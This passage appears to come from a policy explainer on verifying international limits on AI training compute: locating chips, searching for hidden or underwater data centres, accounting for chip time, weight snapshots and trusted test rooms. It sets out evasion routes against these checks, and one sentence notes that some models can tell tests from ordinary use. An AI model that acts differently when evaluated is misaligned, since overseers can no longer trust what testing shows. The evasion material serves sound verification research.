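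The method is less useful near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a chip's reply would have to reach a server there in little more than a millisecond to rule out a Chinese location. A slow connection could make an honest owner fail the test.

The main security weakness is the private key. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location. A computer in Malaysia could then answer for a chip in Shenzhen. They think chips probably need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on this method, particularly if the opponent is another state. Neither a chip kept offline nor a broken one would answer, so inspectors would still have to visit some of the chips that don't respond.

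Grunewald and Fist suggest that the Bureau could make regular proof of location a condition of export licences without a new law. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks for exported AI chips. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had developed location software that customers could choose to install. Voluntary software may help an honest data centre find stolen servers, but smugglers would not use it. The software would be more useful to regulators if sellers had to stop supplying customers whose chips failed to report their location.

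### Could governments locate 98.5% of existing chips?

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, is more optimistic about finding chips. In July 2026 it published Plan A, which Axios' *First look* (2026) describes as a proposal to delay superintelligence, or AI far more capable than humans, until 2040. Under the plan, the United States and China would move almost all their AI chips into data centres that each could audit. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the plan, the group estimates that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and governments would trace the rest using customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. In a podcast summary, Rodriguez and Cox likewise estimate that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could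 declare.

The figure seems to come from the pessimistic end of an estimate in the plan's supplement on covert projects. The supplement estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's compute before a deal without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently and that China starts diverting chips only a year before the deal.

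The first assumption is doubtful, because the US government took 17 months to blacklist Megaspeed. The second doesn't account for chips that have already been smuggled. Epoch's median estimate of these is 660,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.3% of the 20.2 million counted worldwide, and even its low estimate is 1.4%. Many of these chips may be in ordinary commercial data centres that China would declare if it joined. But customer records are least helpful for smuggled chips, since smugglers falsify them, and the plan is supposed to work even if neither side trusts the other.

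Growth in the world's chip stock would make past smuggling matter less. In the plan's scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and 660,000 would be only 0.3% of that. For the plan's percentage to hold, governments would have to keep good records of the new chips, starting well before any deal.

Locating 98.5% of the world's AI chips would not be enough to justify the claim in *Introducing Plan A* that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's chips under audit, because the missing chips could be concentrated in China. Today the missing 1.5% would be about 303,000 H100-equivalents. If China had all of them, they would make up about 16% of its roughly 1.9 million, and the United States would have located only 84% of China's chips.

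If 303,000 H100s ran for 90 days at 40% of their rated speed, they would perform about 9.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is just below the highest threshold among the proposed training bans and more than 900 times the lowest. The supplement's median for a covert Chinese project in 2029 is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of detection. Under the same conditions, that many chips would perform 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would break all the proposed bans.

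Plan A can tolerate missing chips better than a fixed ban could, because it lets the audited projects keep advancing. The AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, since it would have less than 1% of the world's compute. The calculation depends on the audited projects' best algorithms staying secret, because a hidden project that stole them could progress much faster with the same chips. If they stay secret, locating 98.5% of chips may be enough to stop a cheater from overtaking everyone else, but not to enforce a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP.

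## Searching for undeclared data centres

A chip count can show that 300,000 AI chips are missing, but not where they are. Undeclared compute means chips or data centres that a party to an agreement has not reported. Outsiders can search for it by looking for evidence of the cooling, steady electricity supply, builders, staff and specialised equipment that a data centre needs. Smaller sites leave much less evidence.

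### What gives a data centre away

Cooling equipment is the clearest sign of a data centre from above, because chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes how this equipment looks in images with a resolution of 50 centimetres or better. Cooling towers appear as rectangular blocks topped with round fans several feet across, and backup generators appear as rows of long, thin boxes. A warehouse can have an equally large roof, but it has lorries and loading bays around its edges instead of this equipment.

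Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, imaging all of China's roughly 9.6 million square kilometres once would cost about $144 million.

Most data centres take 18 to 30 months to plan and build, so satellites can photograph the work many times. Pictures of the foundations may show how many rows of servers the finished building will hold. Satellite pictures can also expose false claims. In April 2025 the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete, but a picture taken less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations.

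Infrared images can help show whether a finished building is in use. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that heat from chillers and substations reveals when a data centre starts operating. SatVu sells such images, so it has a commercial interest in the claim. Factories also give off heat, so heat alone doesn't show that a building is a data centre.

Data centres draw nearly the same power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. An electricity company could search its records for this pattern, unless the site generates its own power. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. A government might therefore be able to power a large site in secret with such a reactor. Koopmanschap and Barten add that policies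 encouraging data centres to supply their own electricity could make off-grid sites look normal.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that suppliers' public statements and private documents could also reveal a hidden site, because data centres contain many specialised components besides AI chips. For example, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) describes a design for 8,192 chips that needs 292 network switches. Investigators who lost track of the chips could still try to find out who bought the switches.

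This kind of research can succeed despite company secrecy. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes a list of American projects whose developers often hide behind holding companies, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC. A search would be harder in a country with fewer public records and a less free press.

Spies, whistleblowers and careless employees can reveal what a building is used for, which a photograph of its roof cannot show. Defectors, for example, exposed the Soviet germ weapons programme. Intercepting a site's network traffic is less promising, because the heaviest traffic in a training run passes between chips inside the building.

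### Which searches need permission

A government can use its own satellites, sensors and intelligence without the consent of the state it suspects. Arms control specialists call these national technical means. Other methods depend on help from that state or from a company.

| Method | What the searching government needs |
|---|---|
| Satellite images, visible or infrared | Nothing from the suspect state |
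| Informants and press reports | Nothing formal, though the state can punish people who talk |
| Supplier records | Help from the suppliers, some of which may be in other countries |
| Aircraft and drones | Permission to enter the state's airspace |
| Grid records | Help from the electricity company |
| Seismic and acoustic sensors | Access to land or water near the site |
| Challenge inspections | A right in the agreement, and admission on the day |

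Aerial photographs are more detailed than satellite images and can be very effective in countries that allow the flights, but a state with a secret data centre could refuse to let the aeroplane in. By April 2025, photographs from a chartered aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, although the company had been offered permits for only 15. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints.

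Seismic sensors can pick up vibrations from underground cooling equipment, which is hidden from cameras. But they have to be near the site, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a whole country.

Challenge inspections can resolve more uncertainty than any of these methods because inspectors can go inside. But they also let foreign officials into sites that may hold unrelated secrets. War on the Rocks notes that American and Soviet negotiators faced this problem in the 1963 nuclear test-ban talks. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit some sites. Each government chose a number of inspections based on how much uncertainty it would accept, and they never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

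A state that refuses inspections may have a legitimate reason, but its refusal should still count as weak evidence of non-compliance. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute unilaterally. A government that could do this would depend less on access that its rival can withdraw, but it would still have to decide how much of its secret evidence to show other countries.

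### From 10,000 chips down to 100

Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites of different sizes with the ordinary buildings around them. In the last column below, the chips are assumed to run at 40% of their rated speed. The lowest proposed limit on training is 10²⁴ FLOP.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling equipment | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3 days |
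| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10 months |

The cooling equipment for a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents looks too big for the building. The chips fit in roughly 2,000 square metres, but cooling towers are rare on buildings that small. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. The equipment would look less out of place if the chips were in part of a large factory.

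An AI data centre of this size is harder to identify from grid records. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, according to a 2023 estimate that probably misses many Chinese ones. Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also draw a large, steady load. So do cryptocurrency mines, of which 137 have been identified in the United States alone, with an average capacity of 75 megawatts. An inspector could use the records to list suspect sites, but would need another method to find the AI data centre among them.

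A site as small as 1,000 H100-equivalents does not need cooling towers. Its air-cooled chillers look like those of a hospital, hotel or supermarket, and it uses a similar amount of power. Between 1,325 and 30,000 known data centres are at least this large, and far more buildings of other kinds could house a site of this size.

A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container. About 43% of American commercial buildings have the kind of air-conditioning such a site uses, and millions of businesses use about as much power. Satellites and grid records therefore can't usefully narrow the search, and aerial photographs only show the same ordinary equipment in more detail.

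#### A test with four small data centres

Much of the evidence for the 10-megawatt boundary comes from an image classifier that the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It uses satellite images to identify data centres. In the test, it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. These had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts, and one was a small university cluster.

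Four misses are too few to establish how often the program would fail. Even a program that normally caught half of all small data centres would miss all four about one time in 16. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis, and that more effort or better intelligence might reveal smaller sites.

Even a low rate of false alarms can create a lot of work for investigators. If a classifier wrongly flagged one building in 1,000, a search of a million buildings would produce about 1,000 false alarms. If it also correctly flagged five data centres, investigators would have to rule out about 200 other buildings for each data centre they found.

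Other researchers are more cautious about finding sites from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists considers the images better for following construction than for discovering data centres, and it concentrates on sites of at least 50–100 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts with news, earlier research and satellite images. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch admits that some sites will be too obscure to appear in news, rumours or existing databases, and that many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a lot of AI compute.

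The estimates differ partly because recognising a data centre in an image is easier than knowing which image to examine. An analyst looking at the right image could probably identify an ordinary data centre of between 10 and 100 megawatts. To find it without a tip, a government would have to scan its rival's whole territory and pay for the follow-up work.

### When the owner is hiding the site

All these size limits assume that nobody has tried to disguise the building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that they cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger ones would be hard to hide. They estimate that about a million chips might remain unaccounted for after further tracing, based on the gap between the chips produced and those traced to an owner. This puts a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

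At 40% of its rated speed, a site with 100,000 H100s would take about three days to perform 10²⁵ FLOP and almost ten months to perform 10²⁷. Searchers would therefore have much longer to find such a site during a forbidden run under the highest proposed limit than under the lower ones, where the owner could finish the run before anyone ordered a second set of satellite images.

Wasil and colleagues recommend combining methods, since each may catch what another misses. Suppose satellites have a 60% chance of exposing a site, grid records 50% and informants 40%. If the methods work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

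1 − (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6) = 88%

However, one act of concealment may defeat several methods at once. If the site was underground and had its own power supply, satellites and grid records might both fail, leaving only the informants' 40% chance of detecting it. Combined estimates that treat the methods as independent are therefore suspect unless they consider what the owner might do to hide the site.

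Undeclared chips may also be inside a declared data centre, where cooling towers and high electricity use are expected. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests checking new AI data centres for hidden rooms. Inspectors could do this most easily during construction, while they can still see the layout.

### Data centres under the sea

A more unusual possibility is an underwater data centre, a sealed container on the seabed that is cooled by seawater and connected to the shore by power and data cables. From 2018 to 2020, Microsoft ran 864 servers in a steel cylinder off Orkney, Scotland. Fewer than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, but the cylinder drew only 240 kilowatts and had no graphics chips of the kind used for AI. Microsoft has since ended the project. The Chinese company Highlander runs a small commercial site off Hainan.

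Teague and colleagues ask whether a government could train a frontier model underwater with 100,000 H100-equivalents. They find that power and cooling would be manageable. The site would need 150–200 megawatts, and undersea cables already carry more than that. The hardware would fill 75 to 100 two-megawatt containers, although no one has independently confirmed that a fully submerged container has reached that power.

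Repairs would be the main obstacle. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. If failures rose in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would fail about every half-hour. Technicians often fix such problems by cleaning an optical cable or unplugging a part and plugging it back in, which they cannot do inside a sealed container. A government could install many spare parts and connections, but the project would be slower and much more expensive than one on land.

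#### Heat, sound and ships

Once the site was running, satellites would probably not see its heat. The rise in water temperature depends on how quickly the heat spreads:

temperature rise = heat released per second ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of site × depth of mixing)

Teague and colleagues calculate that 150 megawatts of heat would warm a calm lake by about 0.7°C, or by 2.4°C in summer, when only the top layer mixes. Along most open coasts, the current would dilute the heat until the warming was smaller than natural temperature variations of 0.3–0.5°C. Thermal images are therefore useful mainly for searching lakes and sheltered inlets.

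Sound offers a somewhat better chance. Electrical transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, depending on the local power supply. A floating listening device could probably detect the site from 5 to 20 kilometres away, but a country's territorial waters extend 22 kilometres from its coast, so in most cases somebody would have to put the device inside those waters, secretly or with the state's permission. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations produce the same hum. To confirm that the source was a data centre, investigators would probably have to send an underwater drone to map the seabed with sonar, and the owner could easily notice the drone.

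The best time to find an underwater data centre is during construction. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, so few shipyards have experience with large pressure-resistant hulls. About 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables the data centre would need. Satellites can watch the shipyards and track the ships, including those that switch off their identification signals. Later visits by repair vessels might also reveal the site. But a cable laid before an agreement took effect, or as part of an apparently ordinary project, could easily escape notice.

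Teague and colleagues conclude that a hidden underwater site is possible but less likely than one underground or in an ordinary industrial building, where technicians can reach the equipment. Their estimate of how much noise an underwater site would make could be off by 15 decibels in either direction, and no one has tried to find a real site of this size. Still, the difficulty of making repairs underwater is a good reason for governments to focus most of their effort on land. If they also want to cover the sea, the agreement could include a right to place listening devices and run sonar surveys. A state that rejected this would attract suspicion, though it might be trying to protect its submarines.

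### Training spread over many small sites

Chips in different buildings can train a model together. In distributed training, each site uses its own share of the training data to calculate how the model should change, and the sites then combine their results over a network. Developers normally prefer a single cluster because ordinary internet connections are slow. But better methods for training over slow connections would let someone divide a large forbidden run among sites that each fall below a reporting threshold.

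*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets that threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, or 253,440 TPP (16 × 15,840). Owners of larger clusters would have to register them and accept monitoring. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines exceed 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to perform work together. MIRI chose a speed that almost no home connection reaches, so that ordinary people would not break the rule by accident.

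The last part of the definition already covered distributed training, but inspectors would have struggled to enforce it. A site with 16 H100s draws about 16 kilowatts, far too little to stand out from above or in grid records. If inspectors found one by chance, its owner could say it was a small, legal computer operating independently. To prove a violation, the inspectors would have to show that it was being used together with other sites.

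MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a change made to the definition that April. A cluster now also counts if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. The new limit matters for chips that have a lot of memory for their speed. If a chip has as much memory as an H100 but a third of its speed, an unregistered site could have held 48 of them under the old definition but can hold only 16 under the new one.

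MIRI estimates that the memory limit would force a violator to use five times as many sites for a frontier-scale run and would nearly double the cost. These figures come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to much larger, untested networks. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the exact multiples need independent testing. The limit would also require more owners of harmless computers to register, particularly those with older chips.

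Spreading the chips out also creates risks for the violator. MIRI says a frontier-scale network would need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians, some of whom would probably talk. This argument is persuasive for the largest runs but less so for runs at the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which about 325 H100s could reach in 90 days. Those chips would fill 21 sites under the old definition, or roughly 100 if the fivefold increase also applied to small networks. Slow connections would increase the number of sites in either case, but a few trusted people might still be able to run the network.

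More sites would also give inspectors more chances to find one. If they had an independent 2% chance of discovering each site, they would have a 33% chance of finding at least one of 20 sites, and an 87% chance of finding at least one of 100. Random challenge inspections could therefore work quite well against a large network, provided that inspectors could use the chips or network records at one site to find the others. Otherwise, they would have found only one small computer, and its owner might have a reasonable explanation for it. For networks this small, tracking chips from the factory is a better defence than searching for buildings.

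## Checking what declared chips, customers and laboratories are doing

Once a government has declared a data centre, inspectors know where its chips are but not what they are computing. An operator can cheat by leaving a job out of the site's records or describing it falsely. Inspectors therefore have to account for all the chips' time, collect evidence that the operator can't alter later, and re-run some of the work to see whether it gives the recorded results.

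### Accounting for the chips' time

A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 900,000 chip-days available over 90 days. Its operator lists every job, with the number of chips and the time it took, and inspectors subtract these from the total. The remainder must be too small for a prohibited training run. At 40% of the chips' rated speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the lowest proposed limit, takes about 29,000 chip-days. An accounting error of about 3% could therefore hide the whole run. At a site with 100,000 H100s, an error of 0.3% over the same period would be enough.

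An operator could free up chips for undeclared work by exaggerating how long declared work took. If a job ran at 40% of the chips' rated speed and the operator recorded 30%, a quarter of the recorded time would be free. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a study by Baker and four colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, suggests estimating how fast each job should run and measuring how much power the chips draw. Inspectors could then question jobs that look oddly slow, or chips that use more power than their declared work needs. An operator could also submit the same job twice or pad a program with useless calculations. Duplicates are fairly easy to find, but padding is harder. Because sensors can only estimate the work done, Baker and colleagues consider this method best suited to rules under which a small share of undeclared work does little harm.

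Scher and Thiergart describe a cruder method that needs no access to the operator's code. Engineers would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow connections to anything outside it. The slow connections could carry text answers to customers, but not the much larger volume of data that groups exchange when they train a model together. One group of 128 H100s would still reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months, so the method is more useful for enforcing the higher limits.

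### Snapshots of a model in training

Much of the later work on checking chips builds on Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* The title refers to a language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. A large model's weights, the numbers it learns, don't fit on one chip, so each chip holds a share of them. Every training step changes the weights, which means that a copy of one chip's share is a trace of the training up to that moment. Shavit's scheme uses these traces as follows:

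1. At random moments, software built into the chip pauses it and copies its share of the weights into the operator's storage.
2. The software also calculates a hash, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed the copy, and saves it where the operator can't rewrite it.
3. The operator keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and saved versions of the model.
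4. Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the hashes.
5. For each hash, the operator has to produce a transcript that leads to the same weights. Inspectors test it by repeating parts of the training.

The copies have to be taken at random moments because the operator could otherwise load a permitted model's weights just before each one. Someone who had trained a forbidden model would have to fake a transcript that led to exactly the weights on the chip. Shavit thinks this would probably be very difficult, but has not proved it.

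The chance that inspecting a randomly chosen chip will expose a forbidden run is the share of the owner's chips used in the run, multiplied by the chance that a chip took a snapshot during it. If chips take a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of them will take at least one in a month. For an owner of 100,000 H100s, inspectors would need to examine about 24,300 chips a year to catch runs the size of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, but only 60 a year to catch runs 400 times as large.

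Shavit also calculated how many inspectors it would take to enforce a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP worldwide, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90% chance of catching a violation within a month, inspectors would need to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector could examine 1,000 a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about ten times as many. The calculation covers only runs at least twice the size of the limit, because a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit doesn't show a violation.

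Many chips already in use lack the security features the scheme needs, and there is no simple way to determine whether a chip is training a model or doing other work, such as simulating the climate. Shavit accepts that some chips would have to be exempt at first. With those exemptions, inspectors could vouch only for the chips that the owner let them monitor.

### What 300 checks can show

The arithmetic of sampling is much the same whether inspectors pick chips, hours or jobs. If a fraction *f* of the work is forbidden and inspectors check *n* pieces at random, the chance that they find at least one forbidden piece is:

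chance of a hit = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With *f* = 0.01 and *n* = 300, the chance of missing everything is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so the chance of at least one hit is 95.1%.

| Pieces checked | Chance of finding a 1% violation | Chance of finding a 0.1% violation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

The formula doesn't include the total amount of work, so 300 checks work as well for a billion jobs as for 100,000. But 1% of a large site's work is a lot of computation. At a site with 100,000 H100s, it comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 90 days, three times the lowest proposed limit. Inspectors would need about 920 checks to have a 95% chance of catching a run exactly at that limit.

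The result also depends on several assumptions. If the operator left the forbidden job off the list, no number of checks will find it, which is why inspectors have to account for the chips' time first. Inspectors must choose which pieces to check after the operator has handed over the hashes, or the operator could prepare records for just those pieces. They also have to sample from every site. If all the forbidden work is in one of 100 data centres and inspectors take their 300 pieces from only three of them, they have a 3% chance of visiting the right one. Finally, the formula holds only if a check always recognises forbidden work. If it does so only half the time, 300 checks have a 78% chance of finding a 1% violation.

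Honest work can also fail a check. If a fault in a machine or program makes one honest job in 1,000 look suspicious, 300 checks of honest jobs have a 26% chance of raising at least one false alarm. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a system for rival states, relies on the idea that a cheat who wants to stay hidden must avoid being caught even once. A reader objected in the comments that cheats could hide among the false alarms until inspectors got used to ignoring them. The draft calls for an agreed investigation procedure that always traces an alarm to either a fault or a cheat, but does not describe one. Without such a procedure, a high detection rate would deter cheating much less than the formula suggests.

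### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues recommend six sources of evidence, which they call layers. Once fully developed, each should be enough on its own to verify compliance with an agreement.

| Layer | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed records of the code and data used | Attackers have often broken such features |
| Taps on network cables | Samples of the data passing between machines | The most revealing taps need redesigned hardware |
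| Power meters and similar sensors | An estimate of total work, to compare with re-runs of declared jobs | Small violations fit within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Contradictions between people's accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Informants and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check it |

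Features built into the chips show most clearly what the chips are doing. But chip designers put speed ahead of security, and a security flaw in hardware usually remains for the life of the chip. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant technologies. Replacing four million insecure H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Network taps avoid this problem because engineers can add them to existing data centres. A single tap might receive a terabyte of data in ten seconds or less, so it would have to keep samples or hashes instead of everything. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which the tap sends hashes to both sides and the operator stores the underlying data. If inspectors later ask about a hash, the operator has to produce the matching data inside a sealed testing area. The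 operator can also recalculate every hash to confirm that the tap isn't sending out anything else.

The three layers that rely on people need little new equipment, so governments could start using them first. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model and Meta named 529 for Llama 3, which suggests that many people would know about a forbidden project of that size. But AI systems that write code will reduce the number of people a project needs.

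An operator needs only one way round the rules, so six layers do not necessarily make a system six times as hard to beat. Baker and colleagues therefore judge a system by its weakest task. For example, excellent checks on declared chips would achieve little if the search for undeclared ones was poor.

### Testing a secret model on trusted machines

Inspectors can't repeat a training run without the model, its code and its data, which are a company's most valuable secrets and may also be a state's military secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a scheme with two parts. Narrow-purpose devices would monitor the work in ordinary data centres. A separate data centre, whose equipment both sides had verified, would then run tests on confidential material without revealing it.

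The scheme is designed for difficult conditions, in which training spread over many small sites works almost as well as training in one place, better algorithms quickly reduce the compute a model needs, and the rules cover even the most sensitive work of armies and intelligence agencies.

Baker and colleagues explain how two rivals could both trust such a place. The inspecting side supplies and runs the computers, so it knows the results are genuine. The side under inspection controls the building around them and everything that leaves it, so only a short answer, such as "compliant", gets out. The working draft instead proposes at least three small groups of computers from different suppliers. Each side trusts one group and a third party trusts another. All the groups receive the same data, and the answer leaves the room only if their results match. A flaw shared by all the groups would defeat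 this arrangement. A dishonest inspector could also make a machine give a different result to send out a signal, so the parties would need to limit the number of faults they tolerated.

Cryptography might eventually replace the shared room. A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator show that a calculation was correct without revealing the data. In an experiment the draft cites, one such proof took about 13 minutes on a single chip, for a fairly small language model. At that speed, 100 chips could prove about 10,800 answers a day. If every proof succeeded, inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's answers broke the rules. The draft's example service handles 17 billion requests a day, so more than four million forbidden answers could still go undetected daily.

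#### When an honest re-run gives a different answer

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant figures. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again after rounding. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Chips keep more figures, but they perform trillions of additions, and the order of those additions can depend on the type of chip and on how many requests it processes together.

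The draft's author argues that a re-run can match the original exactly if the operator records these details, and reports doing this with a small language model that was already trained. One commenter accepted the argument for running trained models but not for training them, because a single unpredictable component anywhere in the software could prevent an exact match. Inspectors could instead allow small differences. Baker and colleagues cite training experiments in which random variation was small compared with the signs of cheating, though any tolerance leaves some room for cheating.

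A false record can also pass a re-run. An operator could write a "training" program that copies in weights from a finished model, or join parts of different runs. Inspectors can make this harder by requiring random starting weights and a random order for the training data. They can also test whether the model remembers the data it supposedly saw last. Few experiments have tested these defences, and someone may find a way round them.

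### Tampering and equipment that nobody has built

Operators have unlimited time alone with their own chips, so Shavit expects that a determined state could defeat the chips' security. But most such attacks leave physical damage, and an inspector who opens a random sample of chips has a good chance of noticing it. Sabotage in the factory is harder to find. Researchers have shown that changing the chemical treatment of the silicon can plant a flaw without altering the visible layout, and even an electron microscope will probably miss it. The working draft therefore does not require either side to trust the other's chips, and relies on guards, cameras and simple optical parts that both sides can examine.

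Published estimates of how long the equipment would take to develop vary widely:

- Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. They expected most other methods to need years of research.
- Harack and colleagues judged that nobody could yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible.
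- The working draft aims for a system that governments could install in weeks or months, using parts already on sale. But some of its components do not exist, including a hard-wired filter to remove hidden signals from network traffic, and nobody has tested the whole system against skilled attackers.

These estimates depend on when serious work begins. Baker and colleagues found that most of the technical problems were receiving little or no attention in early 2025, and that grants for one leading type of device totalled $4.1 million in 2024. If an agreement came before the equipment was ready, inspectors could partly compensate by spending more time inside data centres, provided governments let them in.

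### Who is renting the chips?

A cloud provider may know what its machines are doing without knowing who they are doing it for. The customer's identity is crucial under the US rule of November 2026, because the need for a licence depends on where the customer's ultimate parent company is based.

To establish who a customer is, a provider can ask for the company's registration papers and the names of its directors and owners. The provider then has to trace the chain of ownership to the top, compare the names with official blacklists and check that the payments come from the same company. Papers are easy to arrange, as the case of the Malaysian shell company that bought 2,400 H100s showed, so the provider can learn more by asking whether the business makes sense. If a company with five employees and no products wants 1,000 H100s for three months, it should be able to say who is paying and who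 will use the model.

Finding out who the customer works for is harder, because a genuine company can resell its capacity or train a model for someone else. The provider's contract can forbid resale and require the customer to name its clients. Staff can also check where users log in from and where the finished model is sent. A login from a forbidden country is good evidence, but users can route their connections through other countries, so the absence of such logins shows little.

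Customers can also divide their work among providers. If a company rents 400 H100s from each of three providers, each sees only a medium-sized customer. A shared register of large rentals would reveal the total of 1,200, though providers might object to telling a regulator, and perhaps indirectly their competitors, who their customers are. Chip owners could similarly each lend a few chips to a joint run. Shavit's solution is for inspectors to sample the chips of all owners as if they belonged to a single owner.

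Governments can check what providers tell them against other evidence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests using financial intelligence to spot chip rentals and running sting operations to catch owners willing to rent to secret projects. A sting tests a provider's customer checks particularly well because it shows what staff do when a suspicious customer offers them money.

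If a violation is discovered, investigators have to decide whether the provider or the customer was responsible. Baker and colleagues propose requiring providers to report signs of a violation. A provider that reported its customer was probably not involved, while one that had clear signs of a violation and didn't report them may have been. But this duty could encourage providers to look less closely, so it would work better if they were also required to make specific checks.

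### Enforcing a ban on research

Better methods weaken any limit on training compute, so MIRI's draft treaty would also ban some AI research. Scher lists 28 mechanisms that could help enforce such a ban, but does not decide what the ban should cover. Eight are for finding secret projects, twelve for monitoring declared laboratories and researchers, and five for checking declared chips. The other three would stop dangerous models and methods from being developed or spreading.

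Research is harder to detect than large-scale training because much of it needs little hardware. Scher cites a 2025 study by Barnett, which found that developers had produced about half the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Eight is half the threshold at which owners would have to register their chips under MIRI's treaty. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers eventually need bigger clusters to test them.

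Scher proposes that inspectors, or software acting on their behalf, review the code of training runs on monitored clusters for new methods. A secret team might still invent a new method, but it couldn't use it on the world's largest declared machines without risking discovery. The review would not help if the team had a large secret cluster of its own.

At declared laboratories, an AI program could read all the code and alert inspectors only to possible violations. Inspectors could also be based at the laboratories, as they have been at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Researchers could submit their plans for review in advance, which would prevent accidental violations and make excuses harder, because a laboratory that broke the ban would have either hidden its plans or had them approved by mistake. Signed statements from several employees would be easy to collect, but Scher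 doesn't expect them to stop a competent cheat.

Inspectors could also test finished models for improvements that the permitted compute and methods don't explain. Finding such improvements would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove a violation, because researchers can't yet reliably predict how capable a given training run will make a model. Some models can also distinguish tests from ordinary use.

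Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective ways to detect secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Probably only tens of thousands of people are able to advance frontier AI, few enough for officials to interview many of them. Scher also suggests international search warrants modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections, which no country has ever requested.

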